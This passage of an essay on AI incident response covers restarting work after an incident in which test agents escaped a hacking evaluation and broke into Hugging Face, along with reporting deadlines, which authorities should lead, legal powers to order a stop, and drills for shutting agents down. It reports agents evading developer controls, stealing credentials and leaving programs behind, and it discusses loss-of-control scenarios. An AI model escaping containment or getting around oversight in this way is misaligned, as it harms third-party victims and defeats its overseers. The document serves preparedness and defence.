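This restart was far more cautious than the one on 7 July, when the cyber evaluations resumed the day after the repair. Outsiders can't judge how strict the later restart was in practice, because OpenAI did not disclose in its August accounts who approved each workload or how many failed. Fortune reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about seven weeks after the stop. A release date that close would put pressure on anyone deciding which work to resume, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project make that decision.

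An invented plan for another developer could look like this.

| Stage | What runs | Condition for moving on | Condition for stopping again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff attack the rebuilt environment themselves | They fail to get out, and old credentials do not work | Any route out |
| 2 | Models without tools | Three days with no unexplained alert | An alert nobody can explain in 30 minutes |
| 3 | Agents on ordinary tasks, a few at a time, with a person watching | 300 runs with no attempt to cross a limit | Any attempt, even a failed one |
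| 4 | Hacking tests in small batches | The approver reviews each batch | Contact between separate runs, or any connection to an unlisted machine |

If none of the 300 runs includes an attempt to cross a limit, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate of attempts is below about 1%. A full ExploitGym run has 898 tasks, so at a 1% rate it could still produce about nine attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take roughly 3,000 clean runs, and even this figure would be unreliable if the agents share information. The later stages are therefore safe only if the barriers and monitoring work when an agent tries to cross a limit.

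OpenAI has built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is encouraging for customers, but less reassuring about tests that deliberately remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

After the last stage, the team should keep its extra monitoring for a fixed period. CISA's 60 days suited spies who were willing to wait, but a company running thousands of agents a day may learn as much in two weeks. The team should count runs as well as days, because two weeks without problems isn't evidence of safety if hardly anything ran.

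### The cost of staying stopped

OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, after a two-week pause in some of its other training. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and this monitoring continues after work resumes.

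At the invented rate of $20,000 an hour used earlier, pausing one run for another week costs $3.36 million. If a repeat incident would do $5 million of harm, the extra week is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a repeat by at least 67 percentage points, which is hardly plausible. If the harm would be $100 million, a reduction of 3.4 points is enough. A long pause therefore makes much more sense for work that could do great damage than for the other work that stopped on the same day.

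The calculation also assumes that people use the week to work on the problem. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment during its pause. If a company stops its agents and then leaves the investigation to two exhausted engineers, it loses all the work the agents would have done and learns very little.

Long pauses can also reduce safety. They delay the tests a company uses to find out what its models can do, which is why OpenAI was right to move safety work first. A manager whose whole programme has been idle for six weeks may also push to restart all of it at once. Restarting the low-risk work early relieves some of that pressure and makes it easier to keep the dangerous tests off.

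## Dividing the work between companies and governments

On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The UK National Audit Office's report *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but had never tested it locally. Hospitals reported the attack to several organisations, including the local police, and nobody was immediately sure who should lead. Many hospitals had lost email or turned it off as a precaution, so some staff passed on information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

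NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and responded using its ordinary emergency procedures. A security researcher who worked for neither the health service nor the government halted the spread that day by registering a web address that the program checked before it locked a machine.

An AI developer whose agents break into another company also has to work out whom to call. Usually only the developer can end the agents' runs, the victims hold much of the evidence, and only a government can compel either of them to act. The developer therefore has to keep part of the work and can't hand leadership to the authorities all at once, the way one shift hands command to the next.

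### Whom a company must tell, and by when

The table shows the main reporting rules that could apply to an AI developer as of 5 December 2026. Two of them have not taken effect.

| Measure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
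| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As above | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | As above | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
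| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable police or public safety agency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal rule under CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | 72 hours | CISA | Not final |
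| US federal rule under CIRCIA | Ransom payment | 24 hours | CISA | Not final |

The European code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets the Act's binding duties (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). CIRCIA is a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The rule that would put it into practice was expected in September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Even when it is final, the rule may not cover every AI developer.

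A company with a control incident first has to work out whether the law requires it to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has happened. They identified one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't need confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It doesn't cover deception in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

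It is unclear whether the July 2026 incident would have met either law's test. Nobody has reported a death or injury. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls during a test meant to bring out hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applied. The European duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the break-in.

### What the deadlines would have changed in July

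The next table shows when each due date would have fallen if all these time limits had applied. It counts from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents' activity was probably related to the Hugging Face break-in, and compares each due date with the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face on 13 July.

| Time limit | Report due | Days after the agents' last recorded action |
|---|---|---|
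| 24 hours | 21 July | 8 |
| 2 days | 22 July | 9 |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 10 |
| 5 days | 25 July | 12 |
| 15 days | 4 August | 22 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, no later than the earliest of these dates. None of the limits would have made it stop its agents sooner, because they start only when a company knows it has an incident. Most of the 22 days between the June alert and the stop passed before OpenAI knew.

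A company could recognise the problem at once and report it within a 72-hour limit, but still be too late to help the victim. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than 58 hours, so even if someone at OpenAI had seen the first theft as it happened, a report due 72 hours later could have arrived more than 14 hours after the attack ended.

Requiring reports for more kinds of incident might have helped more than shortening the deadline. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident because someone had taken administrator control of its package server. If a report on that compromise had been required within 72 hours, it would have been due at 19:50 on 8 July, more than two days before agents took the first secrets. A regulator who read it might have asked what the agents had been using the server for. But she might just as easily have filed the report without acting on it, since the problem it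 described would have seemed to be fixed.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body for leading AI developers, the companies that would have to report under these rules. Its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formally notifying an authority from containing a live incident, and caution against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. The July dates support this caution. The slides also advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That advice suits the Forum's members, and it is persuasive only for some kinds of report.

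*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) proposes tying each reporting rule to a public purpose. If the purpose is to protect the next victim, the company should share whatever it knows within the hour, including guesses. An investigator or a statistician can wait for an accurate account. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, already works roughly this way, requiring an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

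Early warnings will often be wrong, but each one costs little. Suppose a needless warning costs the recipient $600 of an engineer's time, and only one warning in a hundred is right. Sending them is worthwhile if early notice saves a real victim more than about $60,000. Recipients will eventually stop reading warnings if most are useless, so the sender should say how confident it is and what the recipient can check.

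### What three US agencies recommend

The October 2026 guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

Much of the preparation stage is technical. The agencies recommend single-use machines, a short list of permitted network connections, and limits on agents' communication with each other. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. Developers should also write a control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, build tools to enforce it automatically, and be able to block or end agents' activity quickly.

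The agencies recommend clear criteria and severity scores for the people handling an incident, along with drills and a channel for outsiders to report a company's agents on their systems. The reporting channel is the most useful of these for coordination. In July, a staffed channel would have given Hugging Face's investigators an obvious place to send the internet name of OpenAI's package server, once they knew whose server it was.

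Severity scores are less developed. The agencies ask each developer to set its own and list a common scoring system as future work. Until then, one company may rate an incident "severity 2" that another would rate "severity 4", and an official who receives reports from both can't use the scores to decide which to answer first.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also advise developers to have shutdown policies, work with independent outside auditors, and avoid relying only on AI systems to restrain the models they test. They recommend that executives, once they know the risks, take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is sensible for a restart, but for a pause it could bring back the delay that delegated authority is meant to remove, unless the executive gets involved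 only after the on-call responder has stopped the run.

Reporting is the last stage, so a hurried reader could also wrongly assume that it can wait until the others are finished. NSA likewise describes organisations that will be ready to contain incidents "and then report" them. The guidance itself tells developers to consult the practices throughout an incident, and a commander should do so. If a victim hears about stolen credentials only after the developer has finished its own clean-up, they have lost the hours in which revoking those credentials would have helped most.

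*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion article, raises a related complaint in its headline, and its summary calls victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary and addressed to developers, so it gives victims no right to be contacted.

### Which incidents governments should join

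Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed agents that escaped tests and hacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, and that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes. Even 300 in three months would average more than three a day. No government could take charge of them all, so somebody has to decide which ones need a government in charge.

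A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, had found no clear threshold for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that developers' safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalating risks. It recommended that developers define and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments agree on a definition, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who speak up. The new laws require some of that reporting but do much less to set a threshold, since a duty to inform an office doesn't specify when that office should act.

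Gomez and colleagues went further and wrote a threshold for international action. Their eight criteria form a flowchart:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military use, rule it out?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control by the developer? If so, it escalates at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
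4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it need more than one country?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country had effects in another?
8. Was it a near-miss that exposed a weakness others share?

The answers lead to international coordination, a lower-level alert, or no international response. The third step comes from global health rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. The fourth follows EU financial regulation, which requires banks to add up related computer failures.

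Of the ten incidents run through the flowchart, five escalated, two produced an alert and three dropped out. The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was easy to trace. It worked less well for harms that build up from many small cases, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, which escalated only because the fourth step grouped the cases.

The test is useful for finding gaps in the wording, but it is weak evidence that the flowchart would work in an emergency. The flowchart's designers applied it themselves to ten incidents they had chosen, and no independent group had decided the right answers beforehand. The test also covered only classification, not how long officials would take to agree on an answer at night with incomplete information.

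The fourth step would have been the most valuable in July, because someone would have had to assess the May message board, the June alert and the July server compromise together. The third step is harder to use. If "loss of developer control" includes every escaped test, the step would send hundreds of cases a year to an international body. If it includes only agents that keep going after people try to stop them, the step would probably have missed the events of 27 June, because nobody had tried to stop the agents.

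In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers much worse events, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Response plans make sense only when control can be regained, and he proposes preventing cases where it can't by strengthening infrastructure in advance. He also separates accidental loss of control, for example when many systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial cases in which an AI system intentionally undermines control. Accidents should trigger circuit-breakers, automatic stops like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Responding to an adversary that adapts requires deliberate steps that officials authorise one at a time.

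Both kinds of response come in three classes. The lowest includes isolating systems and automatic kill switches. The middle one extends to shutting down parts of a national network or denying access to computing power. In the highest, governments might shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. After containing the system, they would have to remove the threat before lifting the measures, or the incident would start again.

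The July 2026 incident doesn't fit well into the distinction between accident and adversary. The agents were trying to pass a test and were not seeking power, and Gruetzemacher classes unplanned coordination between agents as accidental. He justifies circuit-breakers by arguing that accidental incidents end once someone breaks the link between the systems. But OpenAI broke that link when it rebuilt the package server, and agents were back on the internet within two days. Responders will often have to act before they know whether they face an accident or an adversary, so an automatic stop should come first in either case, and officials should decide only on measures that would hurt other people.

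His framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident. This is a serious gap for the extreme measures, because an official who is about to disconnect a region's electricity needs much better evidence than one who is about to pause a test.

China has placed AI within its existing general emergency system. Its February 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. Guidelines for generative AI services, issued that September, set four levels of severity and four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

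The proposal explicitly puts preventing incidents ahead of responding to them, and it belongs mostly to the first two phases. It would help decide which models need strict containment, but it would have helped less on the night of 19 July, when the agents were escaping from a test of this sort. The strength of the Chinese arrangement is that officials would not have to invent an emergency structure for AI. A possible weakness is that guidelines written for services may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

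### Legal powers to order a stop

Most governments have stronger powers to punish a developer after an incident than to stop its agents during one. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation but does not authorize anyone to order a pause. At the hypothetical rate of $20,000 an hour used earlier, the maximum penalty for one violation equals the cost of pausing one run for 50 hours.

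The European Commission can request that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that do not comply. That power was designed for models on the market. NIS2 is quicker for companies hit by an incident, because national authorities can give some of them binding instructions for dealing with it and set a deadline.

CISA's emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies. A US court can authorize action on private systems, as in April 2021, when a judge let the FBI remove malicious programs from hundreds of private email servers without first telling the owners. Applying for such an order takes preparation, and the order would be easier to use against a program that AI agents have left behind than against a developer's own run. The president also has broad emergency powers over communications and the economy, but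 nobody knows how courts would treat their use against an AI company.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when existing law is not enough. No government has used this last-resort power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would be unwise to depend on it in the first few hours of an incident. Authorities will nearly always need the developer's cooperation during those hours, and the two should agree beforehand what it will involve.

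### The first 72 hours of a case that spreads

In this invented case, a Californian developer's AI agents leave a test environment and reach a hosting company in Texas, then one of its customers in Germany. Hour 0 is when the developer discovers the incident, at 02:00 UTC on a Saturday.

| Hour | Event | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert shows agents using stolen credentials at the hosting company. The on-call responder pauses the run. | Developer's incident commander |
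| 1 | The commander phones the hosting company, then CISA. | Developer's incident commander |
| 4 | The hosting company finds a program the agents left behind. It has reached a German firm that runs appointment software for hospitals. | Each company on its own systems |
| 6 | First joint call. | CISA for the US companies, the German cybersecurity agency (BSI) in Germany |
| 9 | The German firm's office is closed. BSI reaches a director at home. | BSI |
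| 14 | The firm disconnects the affected server, and hospitals switch to paper lists. | BSI, with the firm |
| 30 | The developer finds that a second run used the same credentials, and pauses it. | Developer's incident commander |
| 72 | Nobody has seen new activity for 42 hours. The authorities agree which measures will stay in place. | CISA and BSI |

The commander should call the victim first, because the victim can revoke the credentials. The call should take about five minutes. She says which accounts the agents used and when, whether she has confirmed that the run has stopped, what she does not know, and how to reach her. She phones rather than emails because the agents may be able to read email, and she expects the victim to call back to check who she is. Lawyers can listen, but waiting for them to approve a script could delay the call for days.

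She calls CISA immediately afterwards, even though no final federal rule requires it. CISA may have heard from other victims, and it knows how to reach its German counterpart after hours. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* helped prepare a playbook for this kind of cooperation between companies and agencies.

**Evidence** goes out in two batches. The first goes out within two hours and contains only what other organisations need to search their own systems: addresses, account names, file names and times in UTC. The second contains extracts from the agents' written reasoning, which may show what they were looking for. The extracts can include victims' passwords, which someone has to remove first. Each batch carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme for marking how far recipients may share information.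 The hosting company copies its affected machines before wiping them, because the police will want the copies.

The choice of **lead agency** is less obvious than the table suggests. A 2016 US presidential directive, PPD-41, put the FBI in charge of investigating significant cyber incidents and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, in charge of helping victims. It assigned nobody to assess the AI agents. In this case, CISA chairs the joint call and asks the NIST centre that co-wrote the October guidance to question the developer about the model. The FBI collects evidence but doesn't delay containment to get it. At the end of each call, the chair reads out who is leading on what and when the next call is, so that nobody has to guess, as English hospitals had to in 2017.

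Whether a government can compel a company to act starts to matter at hour 9, when the developer has paused its run but the program in Germany continues without it. If the director refuses to disconnect a server that hospitals depend on, BSI may be able to instruct the firm to do it, if the firm falls under NIS2. Someone from the hospitals should be on the call for that decision, because switching off the appointment system could itself harm patients. At hour 30, no US agency could simply order the developer to pause the second run, so the pause depends on the commander's authority inside her own company.

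The formal deadlines hardly affect any of this because they all fall after hour 14, when the German firm disconnected its server. If the hospitals' involvement creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires notice within 24 hours, which here means by hour 28. Under NIS2, the German firm's early warning would be due at hour 33 and its fuller notice at hour 81. One person at each company should handle the filings so that the people containing the incident don't have to.

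**Liaison staff** keep each organisation from losing what it has learned from the others. If every organisation works 12-hour shifts that change at 07:00 local time, staff in Germany change seven hours before staff in Texas, who will often be explaining the case to someone who has just arrived. The developer therefore lends CISA an engineer who can read the agents' logs, and CISA lends the developer someone who knows the other victims. Two people alternate in each post for the whole incident. Their shifts begin six hours after the commanders' shifts, so the liaison present at each change of command has been there since the middle of the outgoing commander's shift.

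A liaison can also slow the response if everyone waits for her to relay technical questions that two engineers could settle directly. She should introduce the engineers to each other and make sure their answer goes into the shared record.

### Who should lead

The best argument for leaving a company in charge is that it knows its own systems. In July, OpenAI's staff could find ExploitGym runs, block new ones and track down copies of a model. Officials arriving on 19 July would have needed days to learn what "a checkpoint from the same family" meant in OpenAI's clusters, but the staff responding had only hours. Companies also employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

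But the company has a conflict of interest, because stopping the AI system costs it money while others bear much of the harm if the system keeps running. It also decides what outsiders get to see. Johnson describes critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to examine incidents, and who ask why established security firms don't do more of this work. Those firms might know less about how agents reason, and the company would be paying them too, so hiring them would not remove the conflict.

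Governments also have conflicts of interest. They buy AI models, want domestic companies to stay ahead, and run intelligence agencies that may prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret. An official can also order a dramatic shutdown to look decisive. If an agency answers a company's report with classified information, the commander may be unable to share it with the engineers who need it. Companies keep secrets too, particularly model weights and details that would help a competitor, but responders can usually share an address or a stolen account name without revealing either.

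Liability makes a company more careful about what it writes down and whom it tells. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They were right to do so, since victims may deserve compensation and the records could disappear. Still, a commander who expects every doubt in her decision log to appear in court may stop recording them. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues note, but that can't bind an American prosecutor or a private claimant. In aviation, accident investigators work separately from the people who assign blame. AI regulators could do the same with reports made during an incident, while keeping the original records available to courts.

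The July incident suggests that a government agency could help by comparing companies' reports, without running the response. Suppose OpenAI had reported the package-server compromise to an agency by 8 July, including the server's internet name, and Hugging Face had sent the same agency its evidence when it disclosed its intrusion on 16 July. The agency could have matched the two reports that day, and OpenAI could then have stopped its agents three days earlier, before they read the 956 secrets. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the server's name by 16 July and that someone at the agency would have compared the reports. Matching the reports would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

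The most defensible division is for the developer to stop its own agents and for a public agency to put victims in touch with each other, decide which of them take priority and deal with other countries. Responsibilities among developers, the businesses that deploy their models and users are still unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying them as future work. Written conditions for transferring the lead would help. For example, an agency could take over coordination as soon as the agents have reached two outside organisations or one in another country, and the developer could lose the final say over its own runs if it can't show within two hours that they have stopped.

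The second condition would need a new legal power in the United States. A narrow version might let a designated official pause named runs for up to 72 hours, with a judge available to review the order. At $20,000 an hour, a mistaken 72-hour order would cost the developer $1.44 million per run. If a real incident could do $100 million of harm, the order is justified whenever the official thinks the chance of real danger is above about 1.4%. That threshold is so low that officials would issue many mistaken orders, and companies will resist the power less if the state pays for the losses those orders cause.

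## Rehearsing the response and measuring whether it works

An AI developer that has written triggers, decision rights and a handover procedure but hasn't tried them out is no better prepared than English hospitals were for WannaCry, when they had a plan that nobody had tested locally. A test can be as small as a phone call at 3 a.m. or as large as a night's work for 20 people.

### What each kind of test can show

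| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Whether people know their roles, the triggers and who else is involved | Whether anyone would answer the phone, and how long each step takes |
| Unannounced page | Whether the people on the call list respond | Whether they would decide well once awake |
| Live shutdown drill | Whether a stop order stops the agents | Whether anyone would have given the order |
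| Drill across a shift change | Whether the next team learns what the last one knew | How people perform after a week of broken sleep |

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through a scenario and make the decisions it requires. Borchers et al. (2026) note in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* that this takes much less effort to run than a technical simulation and also suits people in less technical jobs. But it usually takes place under low pressure, with events compressed into a shorter time. If a company gave its staff the facts of OpenAI's 27 June alert in a meeting room at 2 p.m., most would probably say that they would escalate. A good result is therefore only weak evidence that staff would respond well in a real incident, but a bad result under such easy conditions is alarming.

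A live shutdown drill that times only the stop would miss a delay like the long one on 19 July, which came before responders began the stop. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI can now halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The drill should also include a harmless program or account that remains after the run ends, like those the agents left behind in July.

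### What governments and companies have rehearsed

In June 2024 CISA ran the US government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from organisations including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the NSA met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. They practised sharing information and working together after a simulated security incident in a system that used AI.

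A second exercise that year added companies that use AI in critical infrastructure and tested a draft of the playbook the exercises were meant to produce. CISA has since released exercise scenarios for others to use. The two exercises helped organisations learn whom to contact, but they were less relevant to a developer deciding whether to stop its own agents. CISA's accounts of them include no response times.

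The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to prepare for pressure from the company's own business and culture. The April 2025 version lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI said it was turning to continuous red-teaming, in which it attacks its own safeguards to find weaknesses. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which was supposed to manage the drills, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes automated probes that test technical controls, but no drills for staff.

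Red-teaming might well have found the weakness in the package server. It would have helped less with the 27 June advice not to stop the run, because only a test involving people could have exposed that problem in advance. Nothing published shows whether OpenAI held any drills under its 2023 rule, so it is unclear what it lost by giving them up.

OpenAI still rehearses in some form. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a large cyberattack. By this account, the exercises centre on public and political backlash, and the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson described exercises in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

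Companies will need to explain a disaster to Congress, so it is reasonable that they prepare for that. But this preparation doesn't give anyone practice in stopping agents. The companies may also hold technical drills without publicising them.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed findings from an exercise on loss of control. The researchers ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

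The players' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if AI agents had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A company's incident commander can look for similar measures, such as pausing a run, which usually helps whether the culprit is an outsider or an AI agent.

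In all four runs, players wanted to shut down selected machines and infrastructure but did not know which were most vulnerable or whether the government could do it. In one run, they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response.

These results are useful as a list of missing plans. They are weaker evidence of how real officials would perform, because 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and the notetakers recorded what players discussed, not how quickly they acted.

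*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials worked through a scenario in which criminals misused a government-backed AI model. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They were all awake and in the same room, so a company can expect the same problem to be worse at night.

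### Do exercises improve real responses?

The most useful evidence comes from the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held a tabletop exercise on mass casualties, followed a week later by a live exercise in real time. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. Of the 28 who had attended the live exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended the tabletop exercise.

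Interviews with 21 of the responders explain some of the benefit. The region was still refining a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Managers chose to use it on the night because the live exercise had given them confidence in it. Hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance controllers didn't have to phone them to ask.

The researchers call this strong objective evidence, which goes too far because it consists of opinions they collected months later. The groups were small, and eight people had attended both exercises. The tabletop exercise may also have suited respondents less, because it was mainly for commanders and most respondents had hands-on roles.

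People who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not. But the two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance, the clarity of their roles and their organisation's command. Colleagues who had practised may have helped those who had not, or the exercises may have made less difference than people believed.

An exercise also achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. The public inquiry into the bombing found that the police officer coordinating the early response was quickly overwhelmed, a risk that earlier exercises had shown.

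There is little other research. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* describes a search of 5,578 records that found ten papers evaluating health exercises. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers work in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, large health emergencies are too rare for researchers to test statistically what predicts a good response.

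AI developers could produce better evidence because they deal with alerts constantly. A company could choose half of its on-call staff at random, drill them first, and compare how the two halves handle real alerts over the next three months. Until somebody does this, the case for drills rests mostly on plausible accounts from other fields, which are enough to justify spending a few nights a year on drills.

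### Measures that a company can score

The first four measures follow the stages of decision latency, except that the time spent recognising the problem counts towards escalation.

- **Time to acknowledge** runs from the moment the system sends an alert until a person responds to it.
- **Time to escalate** runs from the acknowledgement until the concern reaches someone who may order a stop.
- **Time to decide** runs until that person orders the stop or refuses it.
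- **Time to take effect** runs from the order to the agents' last action, according to a record they cannot alter.
- **Key facts known** is the share of a list of important facts that the incoming lead can state after a handover without looking at notes. An observer writes the list beforehand.
- **Decisions with a named owner** is the share of decisions in the log that name the one person who made them.
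- **False-stop rate** is the share of harmless test alerts for which the team stopped a run even though the information it had showed that the alert was harmless.

The condition in the last definition matters because a company that pauses as readily as it should will often pause unnecessarily. If managers count each of these pauses as a mistake, staff will learn to wait before pausing.

### Why the slowest cases matter

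Average and typical response times can hide a drill in which the team acted too late. Suppose one team stops the agents within 20 minutes in nine drills but takes ten hours in the tenth, while another takes 80 minutes every time. The first team's average is 78 minutes, almost the same as the second's, and its typical time is a quarter as long. But on 19 July, agents had read 956 secrets within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert. Against agents like those, the second team would have acted in time in every drill, while the first would have failed once.

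Slow cases often have a cause that will recur, such as a holiday weekend or an alert that fits no category. A company that holds its drills on weekday mornings will rarely see these cases. It should hold some drills at the worst possible hours, and report its slowest time and the share of drills that missed the limit. It should also count unanswered pages as failures, because they have no response time and can easily be left out of an average.

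Even a perfect record may mean little if it covers only a few drills. After ten drills without a late response, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a company needs 59 drills in a row without a late response. It can do that with weekly unannounced pages in a little over a year. It will never hold 59 overnight drills, so it should use the overnight drills it does hold to find out why things go wrong.

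NHS England requires hospitals to test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years, as Skryabina and colleagues note. Three years between live exercises is too long for an AI developer, whose models, tools and staff may all have changed by then. A live shutdown drill every quarter and an overnight drill twice a year would be a reasonable start.

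### A drill from start to finish

In this invented drill, a harmless program stands in for the agents. It operates in two separate runs on isolated machines and contacts a server that represents another company. An outside observer plays that company, so nobody alarms a real one. Staff know a drill will happen this month, but not when. The drill director has asked the executive on duty to ignore calls to her usual number, and has another number for her in case of a real emergency. Anyone can end the drill with a code word.

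The night shift starts at 22:00, and so does the drill.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | An alert shows that a run has contacted a machine outside its task. The on-call responder acknowledges it at 22:04. |
| 22:34 | She pauses the run, which stops a minute later. |
| 00:30 and 01:15 | The director sends two harmless alerts. The team dismisses one, but stops a run over the other, although the test's written limits allowed the connection. |
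| 03:00 | The observer phones to report activity from a second run of the same model. |
| 03:20 | The incident commander decides that every copy of the model should stop. Only the executive may order this, and she does not answer. |
| 05:20 | Under the decision-rights table, the authority passes to the commander after two hours. He is busy and does not notice. |
| 06:00 | At hour eight, command passes to the day shift. The handover note lists the shutdown as "waiting for the executive". |
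| 07:10 | The new commander rereads the table, realises that the decision is hers and orders the shutdown. |
| 08:05 | The last copy stops. It was part of a colleague's experiment and was missing from the company's register. |

The observer scores the drill against targets that the company set beforehand.

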